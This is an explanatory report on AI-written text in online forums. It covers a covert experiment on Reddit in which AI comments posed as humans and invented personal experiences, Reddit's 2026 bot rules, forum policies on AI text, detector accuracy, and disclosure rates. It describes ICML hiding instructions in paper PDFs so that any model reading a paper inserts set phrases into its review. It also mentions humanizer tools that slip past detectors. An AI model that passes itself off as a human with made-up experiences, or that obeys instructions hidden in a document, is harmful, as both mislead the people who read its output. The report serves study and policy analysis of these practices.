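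The comparison with humans is harder to interpret. The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI treatments, but not to human persuaders. Their human baseline includes people who replied hastily or after the post's author had lost interest, while each AI comment was the best of 16 attempts and usually came early. The researchers report that the results held when they accounted for timing. They also compared the AI with individual users and placed the personalised treatment in the 98th percentile of experts, meaning people with many past deltas. This makes hurried human replies a less likely explanation for the AI's advantage, but the experts chose which posts to answer and may not have faced the same mix of opinions as the AI.

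The researchers also excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts they commented on, more than half, because somebody later deleted them. People who delete their posts may be less open to persuasion, so leaving them out could raise the AI's success rate. The researchers don't state in the draft whether the human baseline also excludes deleted posts. On Reddit, they reported 137 deltas from all 1,783 comments, or about 8%, though that total may include comments they didn't count in the draft. The baseline favors humans in one respect, because it credits a comment with any delta awarded in the discussion beneath it.

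The experiment also cannot separate the effect of good arguments from the effect of lies. A human who falsely claimed to have survived a rape might also win more deltas, so part of the AI's advantage could come from breaking rules that most commenters follow. The researchers could have tested this by instructing the models not to invent experiences in one treatment.

A delta is also a public acknowledgement on a forum where people ask others to change their minds. Nobody checked whether the posters still held their new views a month later. Other experiments address some of these limitations: *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) randomly assigned people to AI or human persuaders, and *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tracked opinions for longer.

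None of the experiment's comments carried an AI label, which is its most important omission for disclosure rules. The researchers said disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, but a labelled group could have shown how much of the AI's success depended on readers believing that a human had lived the experiences in the comments. The moderators might have agreed to a labelled group, since their rule was against undisclosed AI.

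### Reddit's rules of March 2026

On 25 March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a policy under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". PPC Land (2026) divides it into four parts: labels for permitted bots, removal of harmful ones, human checks for suspicious accounts, and easier ways for users to report bots.

Accounts that use automation in permitted ways receive an [App] label. The label applies to the account and doesn't indicate who wrote a particular comment. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) explains that programs built with Reddit's own tools are labelled "Developer Platform App", while other registered or identified bots are labelled "App". From 31 March, the labels were due to appear on account profiles instead of on the content apps post. Many readers will miss the label if they have to open a profile to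 see it.

Developers register their own bots, and Reddit also notifies accounts it has identified as automated. The [App] label suits a bot that posts football scores or reminds people of a forum's rules, because its owner loses nothing by disclosing that it is automated. But a volunteer moderator who writes every comment by hand and uses a script only for routine work could also get the label, so Reddit encourages people to keep automated and personal accounts separate.

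Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, often before anyone sees what they post. PPC Land later clarified that this is a long-standing figure, so it doesn't show that enforcement has increased. It also doesn't show how many bots remain.

Reddit checks for a human only when an account looks automated. One signal is how quickly the account tries to write or post, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). Reddit may then ask for a passkey or a face scan on the user's own device, and is considering proof-of-personhood services such as World ID. Reddit prefers to use government identity documents only where the law requires them. Accounts that fail may face restrictions.

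### The Zurich accounts under the new rules

The [App] label would have done nothing about the Zurich accounts unless Reddit had identified them itself, because the researchers wanted to pass as human and wouldn't have registered. The label's main indirect benefit is that once honest operators have registered their bots, Reddit has fewer innocent explanations to consider when an unregistered account behaves like a program.

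Reddit's current removal system would probably have caught most of the 34 accounts, since its older filters caught 21 and the company says it has improved its tools since. It might still have missed some, because a random delay avoided instant replies and each account would have posted only about three comments a week if all 34 had been active throughout. Typing speed could have been a better clue. The typical comment was 226 words long, which would take nearly six minutes to type at 40 words a minute, so a comment that appears all at once stands out, although people also paste in text they wrote elsewhere.

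The researchers could easily have passed a human check, since one of them could have touched a fingerprint sensor whenever Reddit asked. PPC Land notes that a passkey shows somebody was probably there, but not whether the same person runs several accounts. A service that confirms each user is a distinct person could have exposed the shared control of the 34 accounts, but only if Reddit had required it and limited the number of accounts per person.

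The new reporting tools might have helped a little. Reddit now plans to treat informal comments such as "this is a bot" as a signal, so a few suspicious readers could have triggered a check. But the check would have confirmed that a human was present. Investigating an account may also have become harder for readers in 2025, when Reddit began letting users hide their posting history. That history might show, for example, that one account has claimed two incompatible careers.

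The forum's own rule most clearly prohibited the comments. Reddit leaves such rules in place and expects users to follow them, but the moderators would still have had to discover that a model wrote the text. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the accounts also broke Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation. That rule applies whether a person or a model wrote the text. But the accounts posed as invented people instead of copying real ones, and proving that a stranger's life story is false is difficult.

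Huffman has indicated that Reddit will try to separate fully automated accounts from those where a human keeps meaningful control. This distinction fails when one person approves comments for many accounts. The word "autonomously" in California's AB 410 created the same difficulty. Approving every comment also takes little time. The Zurich accounts posted about 15 comments a day between them, so at two minutes per comment, one person could have read each day's comments in half an hour.

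### Why Reddit allows AI-written text

Reddit has no sitewide ban on using AI to write posts or comments. In Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, Huffman calls AI writing "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)". He first wants to make sure that a real person is behind each account. He also argues that low-quality posts existed long before AI, and that Reddit, with its votes and volunteer moderators, already deals with them better than most sites.

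Reddit has good reason for this choice, because a sitewide ban would require it to judge whether AI wrote the text that millions of people post, the same task that put Stack Overflow in conflict with its moderators. When Reddit checks whether an account holder is human, that person can at least respond. Local rules also let a forum for personal stories ban AI text while a forum for spreadsheet formulas allows it.

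Votes are a poor substitute for disclosure because readers can't vote against a deception they haven't noticed. Readers rewarded the Zurich comments they found convincing, and by the time of the draft the comments had collected more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation.

Letting each forum set its own rules on AI text also leaves the hardest job, spotting violations, to volunteer moderators, who lack Reddit's account data. A home-repair forum could ban advice pasted from a chatbot, but its moderators would see only the reply and the member's public history. Reddit could at least help honest members by adding an optional "written with AI" label to the comment box and letting each forum make it compulsory.

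Reddit also has a commercial interest in having human users. It sells OpenAI and Google access to its discussions and promotes the authenticity of its conversations to advertisers. Checking that users are human supports the claim that people run the accounts, but not the claim that they post their own opinions.

### Objections from users

Many users liked the idea of labelling bots but feared that the checks would spread. Several told Reddit they would leave if it ever required identity documents. Huffman says that Reddit wants to "confirm there is a person behind the account, not who that person is", and that outside services should never learn a user's Reddit name or activity. This approach would protect a whistleblower far better than China's real-name system does. But users have to trust both Reddit and the outside service to keep the information separate, and a law on age checks could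 force Reddit to ask for more information.

Others worried about false flags. One user said she lost her Instagram account after the site wrongly identified it as automated. Sending in videos of herself didn't get it back, and she had no way to appeal to a human. A Slashdot commenter pointed out that people who delete their old posts one by one to protect their privacy might look like bots. Even a low error rate could affect many people. If Reddit wrongly challenged one in 10,000 of its 121 million daily users, about 12,000 people would face a check each day.

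People could also misuse user reports. PPC Land warns that they might call someone a bot because they dislike the person's opinion, and Huffman's announcement gave no specific safeguards against this. A Slashdot commenter had already seen Reddit users dismiss comments they disliked as AI-written. A quick passkey check would limit the harm, but repeated checks would still be harassment. Reddit could reduce the problem by exempting accounts from further checks for some months after they pass one and giving less weight to reports from people whose earlier accusations were wrong.

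### Results since March

Reddit's reported progress against spam doesn't show whether the new policy works. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) reports that the company's systems caught 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026, and that users' exposure to spam fell by 20% from a year earlier. That quarter ended six days after Huffman's announcement, so almost all of the improvement came before the new rules.

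In June, Huffman said Reddit was preventing 23 million views of spam and revoking two million fake votes a day, according to PPC Land (2026). He also acknowledged that bots have become harder to tell from people. Neither figure separates AI text from other spam or measures what Reddit missed. To judge the policy, outsiders would need to know how many accounts faced a human check, how many failed, and how many of those that failed belonged to real people. Reddit could also ask independent researchers to run a few covert test accounts and report how many Reddit caught.

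Covert marketing has continued. Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* reports that moderators of a forum on health and self-experimentation changed their rules after coordinated marketing campaigns there. The marketers want to reach chatbots as well as the forum's readers, because chatbots often cite Reddit as a source of honest opinion. An employee of a heat pump company could pass Reddit's human check and post a glowing AI-written review, which a chatbot might then repeat. A homeowner who asked that chatbot about heat pumps would know they were talking to an AI, but could still take the review for a real customer's experience.

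## Hacker News and the Effective Altruism Forum

Reddit mainly checks whether a person runs an account, and a person relaying AI text can pass that check. Two smaller sites have written rules about the text itself. Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers and start-up founders, bans AI text in comments. The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), where people discuss how to do the most good with their money and careers, allows AI text and now labels posts that contain it.

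### A ban that includes grammar fixes

In March 2026 Hacker News added a line to its guidelines: "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments." A moderator who posts as dang said the site had never allowed generated comments, even before ChatGPT. But in about August 2025 dang was still reluctant to put this in the guidelines, because the technology was changing quickly and users were handling the problem well. When the rule appeared, a user called usefulposter started a thread about it, *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments*, which drew more than 1,500 comments in about a day.

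Hacker News's rule is unusual because it bans AI editing. A user who has a chatbot correct the spelling in their comment before posting it breaks the rule, whereas the EU's marking duty exempts such corrections. The moderator dang said the ban was meant to protect these users, having seen many "getting flamed" after running a comment through ChatGPT because they didn't realise how badly readers would react.

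The guidelines name no penalty, and dang calls Hacker News a "spirit-of-the-law place" that deliberately avoids precise rules. One user asked whether getting synonyms for a word from an AI would count. This approach lets moderators ignore a case like that and still act on a comment written entirely by a model. But users can't be sure in advance what is allowed, and outsiders can't easily check whether moderators treat people alike.

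Moderators also have to decide which comments a model wrote or edited. In 2023 the moderator dang wrote that this is hard to judge, but that it still seemed possible to tell when an account was posting such comments habitually. In about June 2026 dang told a user that several of their posts "got classified as genai", without explaining what had classified them. Dang admitted that nobody could know for sure, but said the site was "getting inundated" and had to use imperfect measures.

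When dang looked into similar cases with the users, most had used a tool, such as a grammar checker, that left traces of a language model in their text. They didn't think of using it as AI editing, so they broke the rule without knowing it. A reminder beside the comment box that names such tools might help more than a punishment.

The grammar checkers would also make a ban on generated text alone difficult to apply. Anyone accused could reply that they had written the comment and only used a checker to tidy it, and the wording wouldn't show whether that was true. Banning AI editing as well removes that defence but also bans a lot of harmless help.

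Much of that help is invisible to readers. A user called BeetleB uses a model to correct mistakes but types every comment by hand, and argues that people may notice only a small minority of AI-assisted comments. If so, the cases that reach moderators are a poor measure of how many people obey the rule.

The ban covers text posted on Hacker News but not the articles that users link to. In July 2026 dang said the site would probably start asking people why they had flagged an article, with AI writing as one possible reason. A user asked whether that would make AI-written articles a violation, and dang didn't yet know.

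### Writers in a second language

Several users objected to the ban on behalf of people who write English as a second language, for whom AI editing is especially useful. The moderator dang had already answered this objection in 2025: dang thought Hacker News would be better off with what these people originally wrote, and said that they "nearly always do just fine". An EA Forum user similarly preferred a few grammar errors to a person's thoughts mixed with vaguely similar ideas that aren't theirs.

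This is a good argument about what readers want, but it may not reassure writers. Someone anxious about their English may respond to a ban on AI editing by not commenting at all. That would be a loss by dang's own account, since the same 2025 message described a lack of new users as the biggest threat to the site.

Allowing AI editing wouldn't remove the problem either. According to dang, readers immediately put writing that sounds like a model in a "low-status bucket". Second-language writers who use AI to avoid sounding clumsy therefore risk sounding fake. The best compromise is probably to ask a model for suggestions and then make the changes by hand, which leaves less of the model's wording in the text. Hacker News could say explicitly that it accepts this.

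### The EA Forum gives up on declarations

The EA Forum's first policy required authors to declare at the top of a post if a model had written much of it. They didn't have to declare using a model for research, feedback or copy-editing. The moderators rejected a ban because some authors find models very helpful and some readers don't mind the results. They also decided against relying on votes, because an AI-written post can look worth reading and waste readers' time before they find that it contains almost no ideas.

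The declarations went wrong in two ways, according to the revised policy the EA Forum (2026) published on 3 July. Some people who hadn't used AI, or had used it only for research, added declarations they didn't need. One user thought the default warning box had scared them into adding one. Others posted low-effort AI text beneath a statement that they had edited it substantially and endorsed it.

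The moderators give no figures for either problem, but the understated declarations are more serious. These authors made the required declaration but misled readers about how much of the work was theirs. Anyone measuring compliance by counting declarations would have recorded these posts as compliant.

Authors no longer have to declare anything. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, scans every new post. Depending on the score, the forum labels the post "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written", or leaves it unlabeled. The policy doesn't give numerical thresholds. The moderators say they have set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI writing will get no label, and that they can adjust them.

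An author who disagrees with a label can email the moderators or report their own post with an explanation. The policy doesn't specify what evidence would change the moderators' minds. Authors can also see the label by saving a draft, which lets an honest author raise a mistake before anyone else sees it but also lets someone who is hiding AI use reword a post until the label disappears.

Automatic labels fix the worst feature of a voluntary system, which is that only honest people lose readers' trust. But they contain less information than a truthful declaration, because Pangram can't detect whether the author checked the facts or supplied the ideas. Authors may still explain this themselves. One user objected that the forum was drawing the line in the wrong place, because someone can rewrite a model's faulty research in their own words and receive no label. Another replied that good research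 wasn't the only aim, and that they wanted to know whether they were talking to a person "without an AI in between".

The forum doesn't label comments or "quick takes", its short informal posts, and this is the biggest gap for conversation. The moderators would "appreciate it" if people disclosed AI use there but don't require it, even from someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into a reply. They would ban a user who tried to build a reputation by having a model write thoughtful replies to popular posts, but under the forum's older rules against spam.

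The policy lists only one revision so far, in July. The moderators have also considered letting readers filter out AI-assisted posts, and they are moving more low-quality posts off the front page. They say fully AI-written text is overwhelmingly likely to be low-quality or off-topic.

### LessWrong labels passages

LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, asks authors to mark the passages that a model wrote. Under its previous policy, it told authors who used AI to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, vouch for everything and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. A 1,000-word post would have needed at least 20 minutes, and nobody could check whether the author had spent them. The moderators later admitted that the style condition had amounted to a ban, and that they had enforced it "very inconsistently" on established users.

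In March 2026 LessWrong introduced blocks for AI text, each with the model's name at the top. Authors must use them for text that a model wrote, even if a person edited it, and for human text that a model substantially revised. Authors don't need them for light edits or research help from a model, or for code. Software rejects posts that score above an unpublished threshold on an AI-text detector, and this now applies to established users as well as new ones.

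The moderators' reason is that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author believes. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about something, the author shouldn't have to reply that a model wrote the sentence and that they aren't confident. A moderator rejected labels for whole posts because readers can't tell which half of a post marked as half AI-written the author would defend, which is also a problem with the EA Forum's labels.

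The researcher Neel Nanda often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini turn it into prose in his own style, and edits the result. As he read the new policy, several of his popular posts would have needed AI labels throughout, and he said he would have ignored the rule or published elsewhere. The moderators replied that the posts were fine because they didn't read like AI text and scored 0.0 on the site's detector. That answer was sensible for Nanda, but it means that authors who can get a model to write in their style may never need to label its output.

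LessWrong's blocks are also easy to miss. They use a slightly different font, and several readers didn't notice where the AI text in the announcement ended. One person who used a feed reader to follow the site saw no marking at all. A moderator replied that the blocks were meant to help people who were curious about a passage, without constantly reminding everyone else.

### How accurate the detectors are

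The best detectors have improved greatly since Stack Overflow's owners rejected them as evidence in 2023. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial products on 495 passages that well-known authors had written before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 4%, mostly fiction. Epoch AI also had three leading models write passages from a simple prompt, and the detectors caught nearly all of these. They missed more when the models imitated an author's style from five samples.

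*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested the same three products on texts that included consumer reviews of about 80 words, which are closer in length to forum comments.

| Text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human passages of about 500 words, wrongly flagged (Epoch AI) | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Human Amazon reviews, wrongly flagged (Jabarian and Imas) | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
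| AI text from a simple prompt, missed (Epoch AI) | 0% | 1% | Under 1% |
| AI text imitating an author, missed (Epoch AI) | 10% | 11% | 18% |

A detector that makes no errors on 495 independent passages could still have a true false positive rate of about 0.6%, and Epoch AI's passages weren't fully independent, because it took five from each author. Pangram says it wrongly flags about one text in 10,000, as The Atlantic reported in *America Has a Pangram Problem*. Confirming that rate would take around 30,000 human texts without a mistake.

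For each type of text, Jabarian and Imas also chose the threshold that worked best on those same texts. A forum can't do this, because it has to choose its threshold before it knows which comments are human. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still did well on texts under 50 words, but that GPTZero and Originality.ai were unsuitable for them.

Short texts are difficult for many detectors because they average a score over every token (a word or part of a word), and an average over fewer tokens varies more by chance. In *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), Janga and Zhan calculate that a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts at one length will wrongly flag about 12% of human texts a quarter as long, if its threshold and the average human score stay the same.

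Janga and Zhan's tests confirmed that this can happen. They set a threshold for Binoculars, a freely available detector, to flag 5% of human passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. With that threshold, it flagged 29% of 10-token human passages. Two simpler detectors flagged only 1% to 2% of these, because their average score for human text fell as well. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought Binoculars' false-positive rate back to 5%, but it then caught only 22% of 50-token AI passages. Janga and Zhan recommend that detectors give no verdict when a text is too short. They didn't test Pangram or GPTZero, but their results support the EA Forum's decision not to label comments automatically.

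People also disagree about whether detectors should flag human writing that AI has edited. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a model improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the unedited abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After the edits, Pangram flagged 64% of that group and GPTZero flagged 38%, and both flagged a higher share of the recent abstracts.

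Karr and colleagues regard this as punishing acceptable help. But the model was told to rewrite the prose and make at least some changes, which goes well beyond correcting punctuation. The flags would be correct on Hacker News, which forbids AI editing, but on LessWrong only if the changes were substantial. A forum therefore can't adopt a published error rate without checking that the researchers classified AI help the way its own rule does.

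The same researchers then ran the AI-written abstracts through a "humanizer", a tool that rewords text to evade detectors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged no more than about 4% of the reworded abstracts. So someone who uses AI editing openly is much more likely to be flagged than someone who hides it with a humanizer.

Labels for partial AI use also seem less reliable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) examined essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero rarely labeled these essays "AI", but their error rates were considerably higher when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels as errors. The EA Forum's "Partly AI-written" label may have the same weakness, although its lenient thresholds should help.

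*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes the 2023 experiment that started the concern about second-language writers. Seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, but hardly any essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the non-native essays sound more native, the detectors flagged fewer of them, so second-language writers could reduce their risk of being flagged by using AI.

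Newer evidence suggests that the risk depends heavily on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers. For manuscripts written before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for one of the oldest methods. Editing by human professionals raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%.

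Park and colleagues had no native speakers for comparison and didn't test the main commercial products. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that the detection company Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Most forum comments are shorter than that. None of these tests measured how Pangram classifies short comments by second-language writers, which a forum would need to know before labelling such comments.

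### What a flag is worth

A detector with a low false positive rate can still produce many false accusations if people write most of the comments. Suppose a forum receives 500 AI-generated comments and 9,500 human ones, and its detector catches 90% of the generated comments but wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. It flags 450 generated comments and 95 human ones, so about 17% of its flags are wrong.

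If only 1% of the comments are generated, the same detector produces 90 correct flags and 99 false ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong. The table also shows the results for a false positive rate ten times lower.

| Share of comments generated | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1% | 450 | 95 | 17% |
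| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 450 | About 10 | 2% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90 | About 10 | 10% |

A forum might accept a 17% error rate for labels if they are worded as a detector's estimate and authors can easily dispute them. A wrong label makes readers trust the author somewhat less, but they can still read the comment and reply to it. At a 52% error rate, labels would mislead readers more often than inform them.

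Suspensions need much stronger evidence. If the forum suspended everyone whose comment was flagged, and each comment came from a different person, 95 innocent people would lose their accounts even at the 17% rate. Regular members would face the greatest risk. Someone who wrote 300 comments a year would expect about three false flags and have a 95% chance of at least one.

Waiting for a second flag would prevent most false accusations if the detector's mistakes are random, but it may not if they depend on how someone writes. Suppose the 10,000 comments come from different people, 1% of whom always use AI, and the forum checks two comments from each. If the mistakes are random, both checks will flag 81 of the AI users and only about one innocent person. If the detector reacts to writing style, it could flag the same 99 innocent people both times. An account flagged repeatedly may therefore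 belong to a habitual AI user or to someone with an unusual style.

A suspension should therefore also rest on another kind of evidence. Karr and colleagues suggest looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation. Most commenters, like Tang in the Beijing case, have no drafts, but moderators can talk to them, as dang did with the users of grammar checkers. LessWrong's automatic rejections fall between a label and a suspension. They hide a post from readers, but the author keeps the account and can ask the moderators to reconsider.

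Hacker News and the EA Forum could test a detector on their own comments from before ChatGPT, as Stack Overflow's owners did with old posts, rather than rely on tests of essays and reviews. They could also check separately how often it wrongly flags second-language writers. The moderators could then choose a threshold that keeps false flags below a limit set in advance, as Jabarian and Imas recommend, with a much lower limit for suspensions than for labels.

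## How often people who paste AI text admit it

The person who posts a comment usually knows whether a model wrote it, while a detector can only estimate this. Researchers have measured how often people admit to using AI in journals, newspapers and paid surveys, and in most of these settings only a small minority do. One machine-learning conference has caught hundreds of people who used AI after agreeing not to, but a forum can't easily copy the conditions that made this possible.

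### Why a human relay escapes most rules

When a forum member answers a homeowner's question about heat pumps by pasting in a chatbot's reply, the homeowner may not learn that AI wrote it, even if most of the usual safeguards work as designed. Only the member sees the chatbot's notice that it is an AI, the member passes the forum's bot check because they are human, and copying the text removes the metadata.

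Two companies hold the remaining evidence. The chatbot's provider may have a record of the answer and the forum has the post, but neither company knows that the member copied one into the other. Only the member has seen both, and they would lose some of their readers' trust by admitting AI use.

People sometimes post AI text without knowing it. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) describes an article that a detector classed as human-written, except for a quotation that someone had probably supplied to the reporter. A forum member who passes on an installer's email could relay a model's advice in the same way.

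### Where "AI-written" stops being a clear category

A member who pastes in a chatbot's answer takes both the wording and the advice from the model. A member can also use a chatbot only for the wording. A Polish installer might write a reply in Polish and have a chatbot translate it, so that every English word comes from the model but the claims are the installer's own. Someone else might write about their own heat pump and ask a chatbot to tidy the prose.

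Posts that a model drafts from a member's notes are harder to classify. Suppose a member types "1930s house, bigger radiators, warm for two winters" and asks a model for three paragraphs. The experience is real, but the model may add an explanation of why the radiators mattered that the member has never checked. So the share of words a model wrote is a poor guide to how much of the advice came from it.

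For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let some reviewers use a model to understand a paper and polish their review, but not to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses or suggest an outline. This attempt to leave judgement to the reviewer comes close to what readers care about, but it is hard to enforce. In Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, the organisers acknowledged that once they allowed polishing, they could no longer use certain detectors to find violations.

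*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of 1,486 people, taken after the reviewing was done. Among reviewers allowed limited LLM use, 36.5% reported at least one use that the policy explicitly prohibited.

Academic journals have a similar problem with exemptions for "light editing". Alex Glynn, a data scientist who works on research literacy, told Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, that the term has no clear boundaries and that publishers should stop allowing the ambiguity. Requiring people to disclose every use would be clearer, but readers might then learn very little from the disclosures. In ICML's earlier surveys, about 70% of respondents said they were likely to use a model to polish their reviews. If 70% of forum replies carried the same label, readers couldn't tell which ones contained a model's advice.

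### The gap between use and disclosure

In the largest study of disclosure, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) searched 75,172 academic articles published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with the writing. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on manuscripts submitted to ten cancer journals. Price (2025) reports the disclosure rate at those journals in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*. Russell and colleagues ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles from 1,528 American newspapers, then checked 200 of the flagged articles for disclosures.

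In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) studied 250 paid online workers who took a survey about drones. They recorded when participants copied the questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, and asked at the end whether they had used AI. The table leaves out a group of 51 workers whose survey page blocked copying and pasting.

| Text | Evidence of AI use | Apparent users who disclosed it |
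| --- | --- | --- |
| Journal articles, early 2025 | Word patterns across many papers | About 1 in 40 |
| Cancer research manuscripts | Detector | Under 1 in 4 |
| Newspaper articles, summer 2025 | Detector | 7 of 200 |
| Survey answers on Mechanical Turk | Copying and pasting, or an admission | 19 of 41 |
| Survey answers on Prolific | Copying and pasting, or an admission | 0 of 5 |

False positives can't explain most of these gaps. Pangram flagged five of 5,029 newspaper opinion pieces published before December 2022, or 0.1%. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 190 of the newspaper articles, but it flagged about 17,000. Evanko and Di Natale's detector flagged 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT and 23% of abstracts from 2024. Some of Russell's co-authors work for Pangram's maker, but a competing product gave the same result as Pangram for 88% of 1,000 test articles. Most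 of the differing results were for articles that Pangram had flagged.

The figure of one in 40 is less certain. He and Bu's method estimates how much AI text a large group of papers contains, but it can't identify individual papers or distinguish polishing from generation. They also looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgements sections, and a few journals collect them through cover letters or submission forms. Even so, they would have to have missed a great many disclosures to explain a gap that large. Enago's *Only 5.7% Disclosed AI Use! Why Researchers Need Unified Guidelines Urgently* reports that authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of 25,114 submissions to medical journals, whereas 28% to 76% of researchers in earlier surveys said they had used it.

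A missing disclosure doesn't always break a rule. Of the 200 newspapers whose articles Russell and colleagues checked, 186 had no public policy on AI, so many writers may have had none to follow. Authors may also not know whether their use counts. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) points out that publishers' rules overlook authors' worries about how a disclosure presents their AI use. He and Bu call authors' reluctance a "cautious approach". Glynn disagreed, telling Bradford, "I would describe it as a lie". "Lie" fits an author who knows the rule and answers falsely, but not one who reasonably thinks a grammar correction is exempt.

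It is unclear whether journals' AI policies make authors more likely to disclose. The share of articles with a disclosure rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025. But about two-thirds of the 76 disclosures appeared in journals with an AI policy, and about 70% of all journals had one, so authors don't seem much more likely to disclose where a policy exists. He and Bu also found that AI use grew just as fast in journals with policies as in those without. Disclosure rules allow authors to use AI as long as they report it, so this growth doesn't mean the rules failed.

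The Mechanical Turk result is the most favourable to voluntary disclosure but also the least reliable. Some participants may have admitted AI use by clicking at random, and about 41% of them shared closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordination. Although Xu and Malkin had told everyone that their answer wouldn't affect their pay, more than half of the apparent AI users on Mechanical Turk denied using it, as did all five on Prolific.

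AI agents disclosed AI use more often than people did. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin asked three commercial agents to complete the survey. Google's Gemini refused every time. Claude and Perplexity's agent completed it 63 times between them and admitted to being or using AI 61 of those times. However, Gausen and colleagues' tests of chatbots showed that an operator's instructions can easily override this kind of disclosure.

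### What applies to conversation

Rates of AI use in these studies are weak evidence of how many forum comments come from a model. Xu and Malkin gave the same survey to workers on two platforms and flagged 8% on one and 84% on the other. The workers also had a financial reason to finish quickly, which someone answering a stranger's question on a forum doesn't have.

The low disclosure rates are more relevant to online forums. Journal authors publish under their real names, often have written rules to follow, and risk their careers if they lie. A forum member using a pseudonym has less to lose, so there is little reason to expect them to disclose more often. But a casual comment is easier to label than a research paper, and a forum could ask about AI every time someone posts. None of these studies tested whether these differences would increase disclosure.

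In the newspaper study, Pangram also flagged replies to readers in advice columns, which are a close parallel to forum advice. Invented claims are one reason readers might want to know that AI wrote a text. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles flagged as AI-generated and 100 classed as human-written, and found at least one invented claim in 41 of the flagged articles and five of the others.

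Asking people not to use AI seems to help somewhat. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin flagged four of 50 participants who received no such request and none of the 50 who agreed to answer without AI. The groups were too small for a firm conclusion. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that about 30% of workers used a model to summarise texts, and that requests and technical obstacles roughly halved this share.

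A forum could also record whether someone pasted text into a comment. But about 31% of the survey participants copied or pasted something at least once, so a single paste is weak evidence of AI use. Xu and Malkin looked for repeated copying and pasting of longer passages, which would rarely happen in one forum reply.

### How ICML caught its reviewers

Bans on AI in peer review often have little lasting effect. After the cancer journals banned it in late 2023, the number of flagged reviewer comments fell from 46 to 34 in one quarter, then began rising again. (Evanko and Di Natale call this a drop of more than 50%, but those figures give 26%.) Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that 21% of reviews at a 2025 AI conference were probably AI-generated.

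ICML 2026 involved more than 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. It had one policy that permitted limited use of AI models and another that banned them, except for inadvertent use through ordinary search and grammar tools. Reviewers stated a preference, and the organisers applied the ban only to those who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

The organisers then hid an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper. A human reader wouldn't normally see it, but a model given the file would read it and probably include two particular phrases in its review. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report that most of the models they tested beforehand followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

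The organisers found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use a model, and deleted them. Each submission had to nominate one of its authors as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 had been nominated this way, so the organisers also rejected 497 papers. They removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of each person's reviews contained the phrases.

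The organisers acknowledged that the method mainly catches people who give a model the whole paper and copy its output. If the ban covered half of the 17,000 reviewers, the organisers caught about 6% of those under it. In Dudík's survey, 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used a model. However, fewer than one in ten reviewers answered the survey, and it also counted uses that would leave no trace in a review, such as asking for an explanation of a theorem.

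### Safeguards against false accusation

ICML checked reviews for phrases that the organisers had chosen at random, a method developed in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Because the phrases are random, a reviewer's usual style can't make a match more likely. ICML didn't rely on detectors that judge writing style, which can flag the same innocent person repeatedly.

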